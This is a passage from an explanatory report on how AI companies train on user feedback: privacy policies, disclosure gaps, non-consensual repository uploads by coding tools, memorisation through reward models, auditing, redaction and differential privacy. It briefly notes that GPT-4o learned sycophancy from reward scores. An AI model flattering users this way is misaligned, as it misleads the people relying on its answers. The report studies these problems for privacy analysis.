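Since the public summaries are so general, users who want details have to read the privacy policies. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford researchers collected 28 documents, including the main policies, linked policies and help pages. They based a list of questions mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, and applied it to each company's documents.

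All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. The data could include uploaded files and sensitive details, such as health or biometric information. Companies with many products could also combine chats with data from their other services, such as searches or purchases.

Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google planned to train on teenagers' data if they opted in. Microsoft said it collected data from people under 18 but did not use it to train language models. Anthropic did not allow minors to have accounts, but it did not verify users' ages.

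King and colleagues found that the policies often lacked essential information, and that readers had to piece together the rules from several documents. They recommended a federal privacy law, training only on the chats of people who opt in, and removing personal information from chats by default.

The study shows what companies' privacy policies permit, which may be more than the companies actually do. It describes the policies as they stood in 2025, and they have since changed. The Dublin lab's evaluations are newer, but they cover the EU's public summaries, so they cannot replace an updated comparison of privacy policies.

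### Which facts companies can keep secret

These rules leave large gaps in what the public can learn about training on feedback:

| Question | EU public summary | GDPR notice to users | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company train on user data? | Yes or no | It must state training as a purpose if it uses personal data | Partly, through data sources and personal information |
| Which products did the data come from? | General description | No full list required | Sources or owners of datasets |
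| How long does the company store the data? | Not required | A period, or how it decides the period | Not required |
| Which user actions served as rewards? | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| How much weight did each reward have? | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Meta could therefore complete the EU's form without revealing that it treated a further message within ten minutes as a sign of approval, and OpenAI could do so without saying how much the reward from thumbs ratings counted towards the total. The form also does not require a breakdown of the data, so a company that trained on a thousand chats and one that trained on a billion would both answer "Yes".

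Under the GDPR, users can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, which should include any ratings the company still links to them. But a stored rating does not show whether the company trained on it, or whether that training made the model produce more or fewer answers like the one rated.

Regulators can ask for information that companies don't have to publish. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they use personal information from conversations. Answers to such orders are normally confidential, but the FTC can publish a report based on them.

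Companies have some good reasons not to publish every detail of a reward. Competitors could copy it, and users who knew how it worked could rate answers strategically to manipulate the model. These reasons apply mainly to formulas and weights, and are much weaker for a plain statement that the company treats accepted code, copied answers or continued chats as approval. Cursor and Meta have already voluntarily disclosed such information for some of their models.

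## Tests for telling acceptable use from intrusion

A company can follow every disclosure rule and still use data in a way its customers never expected. Seven questions bring out how the cases differ:

1. Did the user act on purpose, knowing that the act would count as feedback?
2. Did the company take more data than the user's task needed?
3. What happens if the user changes nothing?
4. Does the user learn about the collection when it happens?
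5. Does the off switch stop what a reasonable user would expect it to stop?
6. Does the data include material that belongs to other people?
7. Can anyone outside the company check that it has deleted the data?

| Case | On purpose? | More than the task needed? | Default | Notice at the time? | Off switch | Other people's data? | Deletion checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT thumbs rating | Yes | No, but one click shares the whole chat | Rating is optional | In a help article | A rating overrides it | If the chat mentions them | No |
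| Meta's hearts and continued chats | Hearts yes, continuing no | No | On | General policy only | In 2024, only in Brazil and Europe | If the chat mentions them | No |
| Claude Code transcript request | Yes | No | Nothing sent without a "Yes" | Yes | Works | Code and files | No |
| Cursor's Tab and Composer | Accepting code, but not as feedback | Possibly, with Privacy Mode off | Unclear for some plans | In settings and policy | Stops training, not sending | Clients' and employers' code | No |
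| Copilot, individual plans | Accepting code, but not as feedback | Possibly, such as navigation | On | Announced a month ahead | Stops future collection | Some clients' code | No |
| Codex environments | Depends on the default | Perhaps the whole workspace | Not stated | Separate setting | ChatGPT's switch does not cover it | Contributors and clients | No |
| Grok Build, July 2026 | No | Whole repositories | On | No | The obvious one did not stop uploads | Yes | No |
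| ZCode, September 2026 | No | Whole repositories | On | No | Two switches did not stop uploads | Yes | Partly: outsiders found the storage empty |

Counting the bad answers in its row is a poor way to judge a case, because some faults are easier to fix than others. A clear question at the right moment can make up for a default that favours the company, but not for the inclusion of a client's code. Even the Claude Code request, which does best overall, has that problem. Outsiders can rarely check that data has been deleted, so a promise to delete it is worth much less than not collecting it.

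### Consent, minimisation, context and labour

Consent is the most familiar principle, and it rules out the uploads by Grok Build and ZCode, whose users had no chance to agree. Consent is harder to judge when a programmer willingly shares a transcript without knowing what is in it. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes an audit of agent logs in which a debugging command had printed a list of running programs that included an access key. A programmer who agrees to share such a session has hardly agreed to share the key.

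Data minimisation requires a company to take no more data than it needs, so the test depends on what the data is for. Grok Build needed no files to reply "OK". But a developer who wants to turn past fixes into training tasks needs the project's history, even though it looks superfluous. The principle therefore limits what a company can take only if the user's task defines the need. It is also a better test of how much data a company takes than of how sensitive that data is. A record of where someone looks on a page takes up very little space, but Chang and colleagues used such records to sort their participants' reading into types, including reading steadily to the end and barely reading the answer.

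Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. A doctor may pass a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, even though the patient disclosed it freely. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that deleting sensitive words from a prompt overlooks how much privacy depends on context, and adds that people differ widely in what they consider private.

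Coding agents are a hard case for this theory because their norms are unsettled. An agent that is like a compiler should report nothing to its maker, while one that is like a contractor may take experience to the next job, but not a copy of the client's repository. Norms can also follow practice, so if every company trains on chats by default for ten years, users will expect it. Nissenbaum replies that a new practice must also serve the setting's purposes and values, but people can disagree about those too. The survey by Tran and colleagues supports only part of the theory, because the terms of sharing mattered to ChatGPT users but the recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference.

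The fourth principle treats feedback as labour that deserves a return, as Vincent argues. It covers a harm the other three can miss, where a programmer shares anonymous sessions with full consent and they help train the programmer's replacement. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* suggests that individuals could form a cooperative to buy access at business rates, which would give them businesses' data terms and some bargaining power, though they would have to give up cheap subscriptions. The principle fails when a freelancer gets a discount for sharing a client's code, because the freelancer had no right to sell it.

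None of the four principles permits uploading a whole repository without notice. They differ mainly over training on ordinary chats and coding sessions, where the benefits to users also count.

### The companies' case for learning from real use

The companies mainly argue that models learn things from real use that they cannot learn from annotators or public code, and both GitHub and Cursor have reported gains. Explicit ratings alone may not supply enough data. Chang and colleagues cite earlier findings that only 1 to 3% of users rate answers, and that asking too often makes people less satisfied. Relying on volunteers could also skew the data. If lawyers and doctors refuse more often than students, the model may improve least at legal and medical work.

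Safety is another argument for using customer data. Anthropic expects user data to improve its detection of harmful content. User complaints also helped OpenAI recognise GPT-4o's sycophancy, although OpenAI did not need to train on users' chats to do so.

These are good reasons to learn from some real use, but weaker ones for collecting everyone's data by default. The case for collecting it also depends on whether a company could get the same benefit from less exposed data, which is partly a technical question.

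### What leaks through a reward model

A company with permission to train on private text can still choose which model to train on it. A chatbot or coding assistant writes text and might repeat parts of that private text to other customers. A reward model returns only a score, and customers never need access to it.

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They had an AI model write 6,554 Python examples about encryption and related tasks, and planted invented file paths in 1,489 of them. The paths looked like personal information, such as a folder belonging to "MeganCollins". One copy of a small Google model, Gemini Nano-1, was trained directly to reproduce the missing code. A second copy received the prompts, wrote its own completions and learned from the scores a reward model gave them. In that case, only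 the reward model was trained on the missing code.

The researchers then gave each model the surrounding code and compared its completion with the original. They counted an example as memorised if the two differed by no more than about a tenth of their characters and a model that had never trained on the example did not produce as close a match. They also tested identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method similar to DPO that trains the generator on people's choices without a separate reward model.

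| Training method | Ordinary examples memorised | Planted paths repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation, Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Through a reward model, Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The difference makes sense because a score carries little information. Direct imitation pushes the model towards every character of the original. With a reward model, the generator has to write a private path by chance before a high score can reinforce it. The generator still did not reveal the planted paths when the researchers trained the reward model only on the examples with paths and greatly weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a reward model trained on more varied code, the weak penalty instead led the generator to write only "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python, probably because many highly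 rated lines were comments.

The results for IPO suggest that skipping the reward model removes much of the protection, although the comparison also involves different generators. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) supports this with a theoretical argument that DPO overfits its preference data more than reinforcement learning with a reward model does.

A reward model cannot protect text that the generator has already learned elsewhere. In another test, Pappu and colleagues first let the generator memorise 319 ordinary examples by imitation, then ran reinforcement learning without them. Between 43 and 47% remained memorised, slightly below the "majority" stated in the abstract. The planted paths were more sensitive to the penalty. The model repeated them in 54.8% of cases before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the rate was the same under the strongest penalty but fell to 12.6% under the weakest.

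*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for caution. When prompted with only the marker that opens a user's turn, an open model trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems reproduced some of its training questions word for word, even though the training rewards good answers, not repetition of the question. In a separate test on imitation data, comparing characters missed at least nine-tenths of the near-copies that comparing meaning found. Pappu and colleagues compared characters, so their low figures may leave out paraphrases. But Barbero and colleagues examined the generator's own training questions, not text that only a reward model had seen.

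The second reason is that training on harmless data can make a model reveal more of the private data it memorized earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) rewarded models for answering factual questions that contained no email addresses. They then tested the models on 200 hard-to-guess addresses from the published emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The share that DeepSeek-V3.1 could recall rose from 15.5% to 37%. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, invented addresses used as a check never appeared, so that model was remembering and not just guessing more often. DeepSeek refused just as often as before, so an ordinary refusal test would have missed the change. In the test by Pappu and colleagues, training with a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model had reduced recall. Here recall rose with no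 such penalty, probably because Zhang and Mireshghallah rewarded recalling obscure facts.

For sensitive text, then, training only a reward model is considerably safer than training the generator, as long as the generator doesn't see the text at another stage. This protects the text from other customers, but the company still has to hold the conversations to train the reward model, and its staff or an intruder could read them. The generator can also learn a bad habit from the reward model's scores, as GPT-4o apparently did.

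### Auditing a model for data it should not have used

If a company breaks a promise not to train on certain data, the model may show traces of that data. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's behaviour before and after reinforcement learning. When given one prompt from the training set and one from outside it, the method ranked the training prompt higher about 80% of the time. It worked worst on prompts that the earlier model already answered well, because training had little left to change.

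The auditor needs the weights of the trained model and those of the model before training, or a close substitute for the earlier model. A regulator might obtain them, but a customer of a closed model could not. The method also needs answers that a program can check, so it does not directly extend to training on people's preferences.

A negative result does not prove that the company did nothing wrong either. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Representation to Readout* that reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour without strengthening the usual signs of training, which depend on the probability the model assigns to a text. Testing a model also cannot establish whether the company still has the original files.

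### What redaction misses

Companies often promise to remove secrets and personal details before training. Simple filters search for text with a known format, such as the opening characters of a particular company's access keys. These filters take little compute and are worth using, because people paste in a lot of keys. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) covers 230,935 sessions with a security agent. Its scan found 232 different OpenAI project keys that appeared to be real, from 112 usernames, and one GitHub access token that appeared 1,023 times.

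An ordinary password has no fixed format to search for. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent sessions, lists what its scanner misses, including passwords, database connection strings, several cloud companies' keys and personal data in general. The key in the *SlotGuard* audit was also easy to miss because it was inside a longer shell expression rather than a simple "key = value" line.

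Personal details are even harder to remove. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks about treatment for early-onset Parkinson's disease, diagnosed two years earlier. The message contains no name for a filter to delete, but a colleague might recognise the writer. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, found that a commercial Microsoft Azure tool for removing personal information failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical questions. Even after thorough deletion, a language model can still infer demographic traits from the writer's style, according to *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026).

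### Scoring and training on the user's device

A company could instead leave the private data where it is and collect only a score, but it can't use a score for training unless it knows what the score refers to. In *POPri* (2025), the company's model writes artificial samples. Users' devices compare these samples with their private data and return short lists of numbers showing how well the two match. The company already has the samples, so it can train on the scores without receiving anyone's text.

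Federated learning goes further by moving part of the training to users' devices. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024), each device trains a small model to pick the better of two answers, using the user's choices, which never leave the device. A server combines these models into one that reflects the group's preferences and uses it to train the chatbot.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 40 users with conflicting tastes. Some wanted elementary explanations and others PhD-level ones, and some wanted humour and others didn't. The combined reward model started at chance, 50.4%, because opposite preferences cancelled out. After ten training steps on each user's own choices, it predicted them correctly 93.5% of the time. A model trained on everyone's pooled data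 reached only 52.2% after the same ten steps.

The pooled model is a weak baseline because its data contained contradictory choices. Separate pooled models for each group of like-minded users reached 91.5%, so the fairer conclusion is that keeping the data local did not hurt performance in this test. The local method's advantage shrank when some groups were larger than others, as they would be in practice, although sampling the smaller groups more often helped. Real devices would also have to run the training, which is easier with this study's half-billion-parameter model than with the models companies sell.

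Keeping private data on the device limits what the company receives, but the updates sent to the company are calculated from that data and can still reveal something about it. Limiting that leak requires a different kind of protection.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. For any set of possible results, the training method M must satisfy

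P(M(D) gives such a result) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) gives such a result) + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure and ε sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 0.5, one record can multiply the chance of any result by at most 1.65, leaving δ aside. With ε = 2 the limit is 7.4, and with ε = 8 it is almost 3,000. The usual training method caps the influence of each example and then adds random noise, which makes the model less accurate.

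How much a privacy method protects people depends on which data it treats as the protected record. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides only which of two answers a person preferred, and that worked for models of up to 32 billion parameters. This suits annotators who compare summaries of public posts, but it would not protect the engineer with Parkinson's disease, whose private information is in the prompt.

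Cho and Sun protect the whole record, including the prompt and both answers, but add noise only when training the reward model. Anything calculated from a private reward model keeps the same privacy guarantee, so the company can use the scores as often as it likes. In their experiment, the reward model picked the preferred answer 58.9 to 59.7% of the time, depending on ε. Two methods that added noise while training the generator scored 52 to 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The measures are not identical, because the generators were judged by which answer they assigned a higher probability. Cho and Sun also give no result for the same reward model trained without noise, so it is unknown how much the noise reduced accuracy in this test.

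Their theory suggests that the cost falls quickly as the data grows. For a simple reward model with d features, trained on n comparisons, the loss in quality is at most roughly proportional to

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

The first term is the ordinary error from limited data, and the second is the error added by protecting privacy. Doubling the data halves the first term and cuts the second to a quarter. Large companies have the most data, so they could adopt this protection with the least loss of accuracy.

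A private reward model can also help produce training data that contains no customer's words. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) group private comparisons by similar preferences and train a private reward model for each group. A language model then writes five answers to each of many public prompts, and a reward model picks the best and the worst. The resulting pairs can train any number of generators without weakening the privacy guarantee.

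With ε = 2 and GPT-4o as the judge, a small model trained on these pairs beat the preferred answers in a test set 56.5% of the time. The win rate was 37.0% after private training on the real data and 38.7% after training on it without privacy. An attack designed to detect which private comparisons had been used did little better than chance. Much of the improvement probably came from the quality of the new answers. When a weaker model wrote them, the method did worse than private training on real data for two of the three generators tested. Gao and Yang report that the method still did better than private training when both used the same prompts or the same answer-writing model. Their results weaken the claim that a company must train its generator on customers' own words.

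*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that applying differential privacy to each record separately is not enough for someone who contributes many. If each record has ε = 0.5, the guarantee for a user with 100 rated chats weakens to ε = 50, which is practically worthless. Treating all of a user's chats as one record solves this but requires more noise. Even then, a company's trade secret may appear in the sessions of hundreds of employees, and protecting each employee separately would not hide it. Noise added during training also doesn't affect what the provider collects beforehand, so Z.ai would still have received the repositories even if it had trained with perfect differential privacy.
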